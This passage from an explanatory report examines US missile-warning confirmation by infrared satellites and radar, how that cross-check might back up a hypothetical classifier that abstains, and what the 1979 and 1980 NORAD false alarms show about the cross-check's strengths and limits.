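# Radar and infrared confirmation of missile attack as the fallback when a warning classifier abstains

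## What are dual phenomenology and an abstaining classifier?

Dual phenomenology means confirming one event with two sensors that rely on different physical effects. The term comes from missile warning. The United States watches for a missile attack with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars, which bounce radio waves off the missile or its warhead. Commanders look for agreement between the two before they treat an attack as confirmed. In their US Senate inquiry, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) called the arrangement a "fundamental and critical design feature" and valued it as a cross-check on ambiguous data.

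An abstaining classifier is a program that sorts events into categories, such as missile and not a missile, but can also give no answer. It needs a fallback, which is a procedure for deciding the cases it leaves unanswered. In missile warning, the infrared and radar cross-check is an obvious candidate because it already exists and works independently of the classifier. Whether it is a good candidate depends on how the sensors work and on what exactly a classifier does when it abstains.

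### What the two sensors detect

An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines only at the start of its flight. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts this boost phase at three to five minutes for current missiles. The warheads then coast through space for most of the journey, about 20 to 30 minutes on a path from North Korea to the continental United States, and fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

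The infrared satellite works in those first few minutes, while the missile's engine is still producing a hot plume. The AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), a US Air Force teaching text, describes the older generation of these satellites. Each one sat about 22,000 miles above the equator and turned six times a minute, sweeping more than 6,000 detector cells across the Earth. A cell that crossed a hot source produced a signal in proportion to the source's intensity. One scan every ten seconds gives 18 to 30 scans of a missile that burns for three to five minutes, but the real number is lower because the missile has already been climbing for a while when the satellite first detects it. The US National Academies estimated that the time from detection to the end of boost is often as little as a minute, and unlikely to exceed 250 seconds even for slower-burning liquid-fuelled missiles.

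A radar transmits radio pulses and times their echoes, so it needs a clear line to the target but no heat from it. The AU Space Primer gives the large US warning radars of its time a range of about 3,000 nautical miles (5,600 kilometres), at which they could detect an object the size of a small car. However, the curve of the Earth hides objects that are low and far away. Assuming a smooth Earth and ignoring the slight bending of radio waves, a ground radar can detect a body 200 kilometres up only within about 1,600 kilometres, and one 1,000 kilometres up within about 3,700. A radar on home territory therefore doesn't pick up a distant missile until minutes after launch. By then the engines have usually burned out, and the radar tracks a cold moving body.

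The radar report arrives later than the infrared one, concerns a different part of the flight, and can be wrong for different reasons. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning satellite reported the launch of five American missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the probable cause. The satellite viewed the Montana missile fields at a grazing angle, which Soviet designers had chosen so that the long path through the atmosphere would weaken stray sunlight. Near the equinox the Sun, the missile fields and the satellite lined up, and high clouds may have reflected many times more light into the infrared sensor than the usual diffuse reflection. Their account is a well-informed guess, but an infrared sensor does register any infrared light that reaches it, whether from an engine or the Sun. A radar would have detected nothing, because reflected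 sunlight gives it no missile to track, and clouds over Montana are far below the horizon of any radar on Soviet soil.

Radar can also produce false warnings. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) recounts that on 5 October 1960 the new American radar at Thule in Greenland sent out reports of a massive Soviet attack when the rising Moon reflected its waves. A radar calculates distance from an echo's delay, and one that sends pulses at regular intervals can register the late echo of an old pulse as the prompt echo of a new one. Satellites and spent rocket stages are a more common problem because they really are solid bodies moving fast above the horizon. Hart and Goldwater attributed a false report in October 1979 of a submarine-launched missile to an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, but *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979), a White House memorandum written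 two days after the event, described a decaying object as "less probable" and left the cause open. Neither the Moon nor a dead rocket stage in orbit has a burning engine, so an infrared satellite watching the supposed launch point would find no plume there.

This division of errors has limits. A falling rocket stage heats up as it enters the atmosphere and can then glow in the infrared as well as return a radar echo. Both sensors will correctly detect a research rocket, but neither can establish its purpose. Using different physical effects also does not protect against a fault in a computer that handles both reports, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure.

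### A classifier that may decline to answer

A sensor's raw signal needs interpretation. The infrared satellites of 1980 triggered the warning process when a signal resembled the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles, but Hart and Goldwater noted that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground gave similar indications. A classifier trained on labelled examples would make the same kind of comparison. For each new event, it would produce a probability for each category, such as 0.8 for missile and 0.2 for not a missile.

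The standard account of when such a program should stay silent goes back to C. K. Chow, whose papers of 1957 and 1970 *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) credits with starting the field. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs some amount c. If the most probable category has probability p, then answering carries an expected cost of 1 − p. Answering is worthwhile as long as that is no more than c. Chow's rule follows at once: answer only if the highest class probability is at least 1 − c, and otherwise abstain. (At exact equality the two choices cost the same, and authors differ on which to prefer.)

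If c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. When an event has a 0.97 probability of being a missile, the classifier answers "missile", with an expected loss of 0.03. At 0.80, the same answer would have an expected loss of 0.20, twice the loss from abstaining, so the classifier abstains. At 0.06, it answers "not a missile", which has a 0.94 probability of being right. With two categories, it therefore abstains whenever the probability of a missile is between 0.1 and 0.9. If c is 0.5 or more, it never needs to abstain, because one of the two categories always has a probability of at least 0.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier only has to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on. If c = 0.2, for example, the threshold is 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer.

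Later researchers studied the same setting under the name selective classification. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines a selective classifier as a predictor, which picks a category, paired with a selection function, which gives the probability of releasing the prediction for each input. Separating the two is useful because it allows goals other than Chow's. A designer who cannot assign a numerical penalty to abstention can instead fix the error rate among the answered cases and answer as many as possible, or fix the share of cases that must be answered and keep the errors among them low. A warning centre might well prefer the second goal, since its crews can handle only a limited number of unresolved events per hour.

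All of this assumes the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that they can't be known exactly in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors. For example, a classifier might assign a missile probability of 0.95 to each event in a group where only 80 in 100 are missiles. With c = 0.1, it answers every time, at a true average loss of 0.20 per event, when it should have abstained on the whole group.

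### Why a confident score is no proof of familiarity

Chow's rule handles doubt between categories the classifier was trained on, but it may not catch an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. Most classifiers divide a total probability of 1 among their trained categories, leaving none for "none of these". Given an aurora, a classifier trained only on plumes and sunlit clouds will divide the probability between those two categories, and may well assign 99% to one of them.

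Many simple classifiers add up weighted features of the input into a score z and convert it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A score of 2 becomes 0.88, a score of 4 becomes 0.98 and a score of 8 becomes 0.9997. If brightness counts towards "missile", a source far brighter than anything in the training data pushes the score far up and the probability close to 1. The mirror-like glint that Forden and his co-authors propose as the cause of the 1983 false alarm would have been such an input for a classifier trained on ordinary, diffuse reflections, and it could easily have cleared a threshold of 0.9.

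Designers therefore add a separate test for unfamiliar input. One common form measures how far a new event lies from the training examples and abstains beyond a cut-off, whatever the class probabilities are. The program then classifies an event only when it looks familiar and one category is clearly the most probable. A cut-off that passes 99 of every 100 ordinary events sends the other one to the fallback unnecessarily, while a looser cut-off admits more strange events. The test measures distance only in the features that the program computes, so a new phenomenon that matches a plume in all of those features will pass as a plume. Designers who have not thought of a phenomenon may not have thought of the feature that would expose it, and Wright stresses that nobody had considered the Moon when designing the Thule system.

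### Why "safe" is hard to define

Engineers often use "safe fallback" to mean a state in which nothing bad happens while people sort out the problem. On a railway, if a signal circuit fails, the signal turns red and the train stops, which delays the passengers. Missile warning has no such state. If the crew does nothing when the classifier abstains, the result over the next half hour is the same as a verdict of "no attack", and if every abstention raises the alarm, the result is the same as a verdict of "attack". Commanders can leave the question open only for minutes. According to Wright, a missile's flight takes about 30 minutes, and the president has perhaps 10 of them to decide whether to launch.

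Making a warning system less likely to miss an attack tends to increase false alarms. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the detection system must be sensitive enough to miss no launch without burdening its users with irrelevant reports, which they called "a continuing problem". In 1979 US commands convened 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, none of which was an attack. A false alarm that officers recognise in time does little harm beyond lost sleep and perhaps wasted aircraft fuel, but one that leaders act on would be catastrophic. A missed attack could destroy much of the warning and command system before anyone responds.

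According to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction lets commanders adjust the balance between doing the warning job and producing anomalous reports, though the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles aimed at forces in the field, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. For attacks on North America, the instruction demands unambiguous warning. Its rules for field warning define a report of an event that did not occur as a "false report", and a missile event that met the criteria but that no operator released as a "mission failure".

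Chow's rule can also handle errors with unequal losses. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, M the loss from a miss and c the loss from abstaining, and let p now stand for the probability of a missile. The classifier should answer "missile" if p is at least 1 − c/F, and "not a missile" only if p is at most c/M. With F = 1, M = 10 and c = 0.1, the upper threshold stays at 0.9 while the lower one falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the event at 0.06 that earlier received a confident "not a missile" now goes to the fallback. If F and M are both 1,000 and c is still 0.1, the classifier must be 99.99 per cent sure before it answers, so nearly every difficult case would go to the fallback.

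That outcome looks prudent only because c is so small, and the designers of a warning system can't set c freely. The penalty for abstaining has to include the fallback's delay, false alarms and misses. In the earlier simple case, where every error carries a penalty of 1, a fallback that gets one in ten of the declined events wrong makes c at least 0.1, so the classifier should abstain only where its own chance of error is higher than that. A fallback can be safe here only in the sense that it makes fewer and less serious errors on the events it receives than the classifier would have made, and does so in the time that remains.

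The question is whether infrared and radar confirmation meets that standard when a classifier in the warning chain abstains, and whether it would still do so if both sensor chains came to depend on the same learned components, such as a common model or training set. The cross-check is publicly documented, but no public document shows an abstaining classifier at work in US strategic warning, so any account of how one would behave there is hypothetical. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, judge it highly likely that advanced AI is being integrated into US nuclear command systems, but they infer this from official statements and open literature because much of the subject is classified.

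## How does the United States confirm a missile attack with two kinds of sensor?

The United States confirms a missile attack in stages. An infrared satellite detects the launch within a minute or two, and radar detects the missile some minutes later. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters, compares the reports and tells both governments whether North America is under attack. Officers start conferring as soon as the first report comes in, before radar can confirm it.

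### From the plume to the president

The satellites send their data to the Mission Control Station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. According to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive on the duties of each warning unit, the squadron there analyses and validates the data before passing it on. Hayes estimates that its crews see 6 to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, and in a regional war the combatants may fire hundreds in a day. Much of the crews' work is therefore deciding whose missile it is and where it is going.

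Instruction 534-16, the 2011 Strategic Command text that Hayes analysed, divides the job into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from known satellites and from background noise such as an aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means using features such as location and heading to work out whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres by computer link or by voice. A classifier that separated plumes from sunlit clouds would count as detection here. The command released the instruction in redacted form in 2018, and Hayes warns that a newer text may have replaced it.

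At NORAD, a team correlates the reports from different sensors, and the commander assesses whether they amount to an attack on North America. Meanwhile, a series of conferences brings in more people. Richard Cammarota, an Air Force officer, described the first step in Air & Space Forces Magazine in the mid-1980s. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon opened a Missile Display Conference with NORAD and the command that ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and NORAD's duty director quickly told the others whether the launch threatened North America. If it might, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a later missile attack conference, held as the evidence grows stronger, and a final one to transmit any orders. These link the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command. The 2011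 instruction uses other names, "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences.

A declassified record from about 1980, held by the National Security Archive, shows how quickly officers assessed one launch. On the evening of 14 March, US sensors detected two Soviet missiles rising from the Kuril Islands. An early track fits many possible endpoints, which operators draw as a fan, and one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference at 21:32 and ended it five minutes later, after working out that both missiles would land in Kamchatka. Some precautions began before that assessment was settled. The bomber and missile command changed its readiness at 21:30, and the president's emergency command aircraft began to roll at 21:32.

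NORAD's assessment also includes a confidence level. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) says that when sensor data indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence", the White House receives an alert and the president and advisers convene. Individual sites also rate their reports. Cammarota noted that the operator of a Pave Paws radar, the type then guarding the coasts, passed on how confident he or she was that the report was valid. Agreement between infrared and radar would be a good reason to raise the confidence level, but neither source links a level to a number of sensors.

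### How long infrared stands alone

Radar cannot support the infrared report until the missile rises above the radar's horizon, and flight mechanics determine most of that delay. The southern Urals are roughly 9,000 kilometres from Montana. A missile flying that distance on the path that needs the least energy peaks about 1,300 kilometres up and lands after about 32 minutes. A radar directly under the middle of the path first has a clear line to the missile about seven minutes after launch, when the missile is about 700 kilometres up. A radar 2,000 kilometres short of the target first has a clear line about 13 minutes after launch.

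A missile launched from a submarine 2,500 kilometres away climbs to an altitude of only about 560 kilometres, but it starts much closer, so a radar near the target can detect it about four minutes after launch.

| Minutes after launch | Intercontinental missile (9,000 km) | Submarine-launched missile (2,500 km) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the plume | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Ground station reports the launch | 3–4 | 3–4 |
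| Engines burn out | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Radar detects the missile | 7–13, depending on the radar's position | 4 |
| Impact | 32 | 15 |

These estimates assume a smooth Earth and a radar that faces the right way. Operators need a little longer to establish a track and predict where it ends. The two-minute figure for the ground station's report comes from a fictional vignette by Falcone and colleagues that draws on open sources.

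Infrared is therefore the only evidence for about 5 to 12 minutes of the intercontinental attack, but for only 2 or 3 minutes of the submarine attack. Falcone and colleagues estimate that the launch sequence for a US counterstrike takes at least five minutes. To launch land-based missiles before impact, the president would have to give the order by about minute 27 of the intercontinental attack, which leaves 14 to 20 minutes after radar detection for NORAD's assessment, the briefing and the decision. By the same calculation, the submarine attack leaves only six minutes, even though the wait for radar is shorter. A flatter trajectory would leave even less time, because the missile would arrive sooner and stay below the horizon for more of its flight.

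Hays gives similar figures for total warning time, 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for a submarine-launched one. A hypothetical classifier in the infrared chain would have to answer or abstain at about minute 2 or 3. If it abstained on an intercontinental missile, the radar could not begin to confirm or rule out the attack for another 4 to 11 minutes.

### What Strategic Command's instruction measures

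Under Instruction 534-16, commanders rate their system's warning coverage by its ability "to provide dual phenomenology detection" of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. The instruction derives this rating from separate ratings for infrared and radar, each based on the share of a defined threat area that the system can cover. Less than 25 per cent is red, 25 to 74.9 per cent is yellow, and 75 per cent or more is green.

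Rating the two systems separately can overstate how much area both cover. If infrared and radar each cover 75 per cent of an area, both are rated green, but the overlap could be as little as 50 per cent because their gaps may lie in different places. Two yellow systems at 40 per cent each might not overlap at all. In practice, Space Operations Command says its satellites have global coverage, so the overlap should be close to the area the radars cover. Hayes quotes no rule for combining the two colours into one. The colours also measure only area, not the probability that the sensors would detect a particular launch or that a crew would interpret it correctly.

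The instruction has a separate standard, "stereo" coverage, which uses two sensors of the same kind and could be mistaken for dual phenomenology. For forces in the field, an area gets a green rating only if two infrared satellites can watch all of it from different angles. Two lines of sight locate a missile in three dimensions, and they might expose a reflection that reaches only one satellite. But both satellites detect heat, so any source that gives off heat in every direction will register on both.

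Field forces receive a faster but less reliable warning, called "assured" warning in the instruction. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a message. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one.

The same satellites and Mission Control Station serve both purposes, so one launch can produce a quick warning for troops in South Korea and a more careful report for national leaders. Hayes notes that bad data or a fault in the shared infrared system could affect both at once. A president might also hear of the quick warning before NORAD has finished the careful report, and a quick warning is not necessarily based on strong evidence.

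### What has to wait for the second sensor?

Published accounts disagree about the two-sensor rule, largely because they concern different decisions. Saltini and colleagues apply it to the earliest decision, writing that an alert in the United States requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems, such as a satellite and a radar. They cite no source for this, and the historical record contradicts it if "alert" includes calling a conference. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* reports that officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference because of a false report from a single radar in Oregon on 3 October 1979.

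Hays calls dual phenomenology a "requirement", but he also writes that satellite indications alone "might be sufficient to wake the President". These statements are consistent if the requirement applies to confirming an attack but not to telling the president about a possible one. He cites no official text for either statement.

Cammarota wrote in the 1980s that "no significant action" occurred until a source other than the satellites had verified the sighting, unless there was "early, substantial single-source evidence". He defined neither phrase. Hundreds of plumes rising from known missile fields would presumably count as substantial, so the exception would cover the large attack that the system exists to detect. "Significant action" also can't include every precaution, given how early the emergency aircraft moved on 14 March.

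*Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 War on the Rocks article by a Navy officer and an Energy Department scientist, refers to two independent sources that use different physical principles, but its example pairs infrared with the satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions. That combination can establish beyond doubt that an attack is nuclear, though only after the first warhead has exploded, so it cannot replace radar if leaders want confirmation before a detonation.

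The clearest official wording is in Space Operations Command's 2022 directive, which states that the outputs of the infrared satellites "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". It describes the satellites and the ground radars as "separate and distinct systems" that contribute to confirming an attack. Instruction 534-16 requires strategic warning to be unambiguous. Together the two texts amount to an official two-sensor standard for strategic warning, at least when the first report comes from a satellite. They leave open whether radar alone could meet the standard, which matters if the satellites miss a missile. The directive is also about units and their duties, and the quoted sentence describes a limitation of the satellites. It does not specify what a commander must do when the second sensor reports nothing.

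There is even less public evidence on whether the United States requires radar confirmation before launching. Hays describes one option, launch on tactical warning, as retaliation upon "unambiguous confirmation" of a large attack. Read alongside the directive, that would make radar confirmation a condition for launching. But Hays adds that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it plans mainly to use this option, wait for the first detonations or ride out the attack. The passages Hayes quotes from Instruction 534-16 set no condition for launching.

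The president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and no source here describes a device or law that withholds that authority until both kinds of sensor detect an attack. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a former commander of NORAD, treats the possibility that a president will launch on an uncertain, false warning as a serious danger. He proposes a delayed response, which the president could cancel if the attack proved unreal. This proposal would be much less useful if the weapons already could not be launched without confirmation from a second sensor.

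On this evidence, one sensor is enough to start a conference and probably enough to wake the president, but official text requires more than the satellites for unambiguous warning. Whether the president then waits for the radar depends on judgement and how many minutes are left.

### The sensors at the end of 2026

In September 2026, the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, the oldest infrared satellites in the system. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, counts 23 of these spinning satellites since the first launch in 1970. The last two took part in a manoeuvring exercise early in September and then moved into a graveyard orbit.

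The retirement of the older satellites leaves the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) as the main system. Each of its satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, carries one sensor that scans on a fixed routine and one that operators can point at a chosen area. Hensley, Caviness and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense*, describe this mix of scanning and staring as more sensitive than the older satellites. Other SBIRS sensors travel in long elliptical orbits and cover selected regions part of the time.

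While two generations of infrared satellites operated together, a disagreement between them might have revealed a design flaw in one. That limited check is unavailable until the replacements arrive. The Space Force is preparing to field them as Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, and the Space Development Agency is adding tracking satellites in several batches. Hays sees a difficulty in mixing these sensors, because SBIRS has passed a formal certification for nuclear warning and many of the newer sensors have not. Commanders will therefore need a way to weigh a report from an uncertified satellite against one from SBIRS.

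The radars have changed less. The main warning radars, called Upgraded Early Warning Radars, are at Cape Cod in Massachusetts, Beale in California, Clear in Alaska, Thule (now Pituffik) in Greenland and Fylingdales in the United Kingdom. An older radar at Cavalier, North Dakota, faces north and helps to characterise an attack. Cammarota's account lists the Cobra Dane radar in the Aleutian Islands among the warning sensors, but the 2022 directive explicitly excludes it from the units that perform the missile warning mission. Radars built for missile defence, on land and on Navy ships, can also provide tracks.

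Most of these sites face the routes over the Arctic or the oceans to the east and west. Two more Pave Paws radars, in Georgia and Texas, once faced south, but the Air Force closed both and moved the Texas antenna faces to Alaska. Hays reports concern among analysts that this left an exploitable gap. Satellites would still detect the plume of a missile approaching from the southern oceans, but the missile might reach its target without crossing a warning radar's field of view.

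### Attacks that only one sensor type detects

The two-sensor test works best against ballistic missiles, which burn brightly and then fly high. A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a weapon into a low orbit, then brakes it so that it descends before completing one orbit. China tested such a vehicle in July and August 2021, according to Hays. The infrared satellites would detect the launch, but at first it could look like an ordinary spacecraft launch. A weapon at a height of 150 kilometres would rise above a radar's horizon only about 1,400 kilometres away and cover that distance in three minutes. It could also take the longer route around the Earth and arrive from the south.

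A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched by a rocket, then glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. Satellites can detect its booster's plume as usual, but a ground radar cannot detect the vehicle at a height of 50 kilometres until it is about 800 kilometres away. At five kilometres a second, that leaves less than three minutes before it arrives. Because the vehicle can turn, an early track is also a poorer guide to where it will land. Any radar confirmation would come too late to help a president who needs most of that time for the launch sequence alone.

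The Mitchell Institute (2022) recommends filling this gap with layers of sensors in low, medium, geosynchronous and polar orbits that would follow a manoeuvring missile from launch to target. This network would give commanders much better tracks and be harder to destroy. Where the new layers are infrared, though, they would confirm one infrared report with another. They would protect against the failure of one satellite, or a glint visible from only one angle, but would do little against an error that comes from relying on heat.

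Cruise missiles can escape both kinds of sensor, and dual phenomenology offers little help when neither gives a dependable first report. Cruise missiles have small jet engines that give off far less heat than a large rocket, and they fly low. A ground-level radar has a line of sight to an object 100 metres up only within about 36 kilometres, which a missile flying at airliner speed covers in a little over two minutes. Radar aircraft can search from above, but they cannot patrol everywhere all the time. In April 2019, NORAD's commander, O'Shaughnessy (2019), told the US Senate that detecting and defeating cruise missiles was among his highest priorities. Morrison, Charron and Fergusson (2026) write that NORAD's Cold War posture also handles one-way attack drones and surveillance balloons badly, and Hayes doubts that a warning system built around ballistic missiles can keep up with cruise missiles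 and drones.

An enemy can also disable one of the two kinds of sensor. John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called the SBIRS satellites "big, fat, juicy targets", and Hays lists ways of attacking satellites that are now in development or in service, including missiles, spacecraft that approach them in orbit, cyber intrusions and jamming. The radars are large buildings at publicly known locations. Strategic Command keeps backups for its control stations, including one that should keep working in a nuclear war, and radar crews can report by telephone if the data lines fail. These measures protect processing and reporting, but they can't replace infrared data that no satellite has collected.

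When one type of sensor is out of action, commanders must decide whether to still require confirmation from two. If they do, an attacker can leave every later report unconfirmed by disabling either the satellites or the radars. *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes a milder version of this problem in the network that detects nuclear explosions, where software that waits for several sensors to agree lowers the chance of any report at all. Insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome". If commanders accept a single sensor, they give up the cross-check during a crisis, when jamming and false data are most likely. Losing a sensor may itself be evidence of an attack, but satellites and radars also break down on their own.

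## What did the cross-check catch, and miss, in past false alarms?

No one has attacked North America with ballistic missiles, so most of the evidence on how the cross-check performs comes from false alarms. These result mainly from sensing errors and processing errors. In a sensing error, a satellite or radar responds to something real that isn't an attacking missile, such as the Moon. In a processing error, a computer or communication link generates a report of missiles that no sensor has detected.

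A second sensor can expose either kind of error only if its data reach the officers without passing through the place where the error arose. The two best-documented American false alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, were both processing errors that arose in equipment handling both satellite and radar reports.

### Test data on a live display

On 9 November 1979 a simulated mass attack appeared on the live warning display at NORAD's operations centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the sequence to President Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979) forwarded as *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's crew could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon's command centre called a Threat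 Assessment Conference.

Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed things that did not fit a real attack. Their centres received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites had registered no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers reviewed the satellites' raw data and checked with the radar sites. Brown wrote that the conference judged that the attack was not real less than six minutes after the first alarm.

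The cross-check worked in this episode mainly because sensor data reached SAC and the Pentagon by a route that avoided the faulty display. Officers consulted both kinds of sensor, but the difference in physics contributed little, so the episode is less of a success for dual phenomenology than it looks. The satellites had detected no launches, which was enough to contradict a mass attack, and a second infrared satellite with its own line to the Pentagon would have been about as useful as a radar. A simulation that included both plumes and radar tracks could have badly misled an officer who had only NORAD's display, because it would have appeared to meet the two-sensor test.

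Accounts differ on how smoothly this went. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD took eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles to conclude that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown also told Carter that no US nuclear forces had increased their alert, though he acknowledged that air defence fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bomber and missile forces were on full alert.

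Investigators never established exactly how the test data reached the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers somehow fed the live display. It calls the newspapers' account, that a technician had loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. After tests that ended in February 1980, NORAD's commander wrote in a letter published by the Archive that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

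Brown had already assured Carter that a repeat was impossible because connecting the test computer without warning was now banned. NORAD later moved testing to a separate site. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, put the site's cost at $16 million.

Before that site opened, test data was reported as real twice more, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980, the computer at a new Pave Paws radar in California that was not yet in service processed a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. The next day, during a test of the infrared satellite system, an operator at a ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, which sent out test data as real. NORAD called a low-level conference each time, and no forces reacted.

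In the Australian case, the error entered the sensor data before it left the ground station, so a direct line from there to SAC would presumably have carried the same false data as the line to NORAD. Radar and satellite reports could have contradicted each other because the two systems had separate ground equipment. In this case, though, staff recognised the error because they knew about the test. The organisers had notified all participants 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open between them, precautions that work only for planned events.

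### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD used a minicomputer to turn its warning results into messages for the other command posts. It sent messages constantly to check that the lines were working, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began randomly replacing some of those zeros with 2s. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that the messages had none of the standard safeguards for detecting such errors.

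SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. In under two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes the display showed 2,020 missile detections from the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. These timings come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter.

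Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce, and the posts were receiving different numbers when they should have had the same data. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, wrote that they recognized the error in two to three minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, and it did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display. The conference prompted Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off.

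NORAD's own screen stayed clear throughout because its data arrived by another route. When SAC telephoned, NORAD's staff could truthfully say they had no sign of missiles, but they could not see what their system was sending to everyone else. Direct sensor data helped settle the contradiction. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a military talking paper, records that no sensor had detected anything and that the direct link from the Pave Paws radars carried no reports.

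Hart and Goldwater explain that only the satellites and the Pave Paws radars had direct lines to all four main command posts, because those sensors were meant to detect submarine-launched missiles. Data from the northern radars went only to NORAD, so SAC could not directly check 2,020 missiles attributed to those radars. It could ask NORAD, or it could note that the satellites had registered no launches. In this part of the episode, the satellites did provide a useful second check, because SAC received their data directly.

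After the 3 June error, engineers added a software trap to catch a repeat. NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, which recurred on 6 June. The trap, an automatic check inside the faulty system, missed the error and did not stop the false messages. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Comparison with the sensors again exposed the error, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. SAC stood down after 17 minutes.

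After the false alarms, NORAD switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, though this meant losing some displays that its staff used for detailed assessment. It added a screen showing what it was sending and programs to trace each message as it was prepared, and it stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines. The command posts also kept voice circuits open so that staff could quickly identify false displays. SAC's duty officer had been required to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under the new rules, in most conditions, he would first compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors.

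Engineers were less sure that the 46-cent chip was the cause than its fame suggests. Ford Aerospace concluded that it was, but Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests. The comparison with sensor data had worked even though nobody knew what was wrong, a considerable advantage over a check designed for one known fault.

### What the check did not prevent

In both 1979 and 1980 the cross-check stopped the alarm from going further, but only after aircraft had taken off or started their engines. Hart and Goldwater considered SAC's move prudent, since bombers need time to escape, and denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. GAO was more concerned, writing in 1981 that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis" and testifying four years later that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

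The sensors might also have detected a real launch during a false alarm. In *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the National Security Archive summarises an argument by Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, that a simultaneous Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have made officers more inclined to believe the alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* raises the same possibility. Brown counted 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. If they came at random times, the chance of one during a given 32-minute alarm was about 1 in 300. The test's direction would usually have shown that it was not an attack, but a real plume would have removed the simplest reason to doubt the alarm, which was that the sensors had detected no launch.

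Hart and Goldwater described an "air of confusion" once officers knew the data were false, and they also worried about whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. After comparisons have exposed several computer faults in a row, officers have a reason to expect the next alarm to be another.

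### When the sensor itself was wrong

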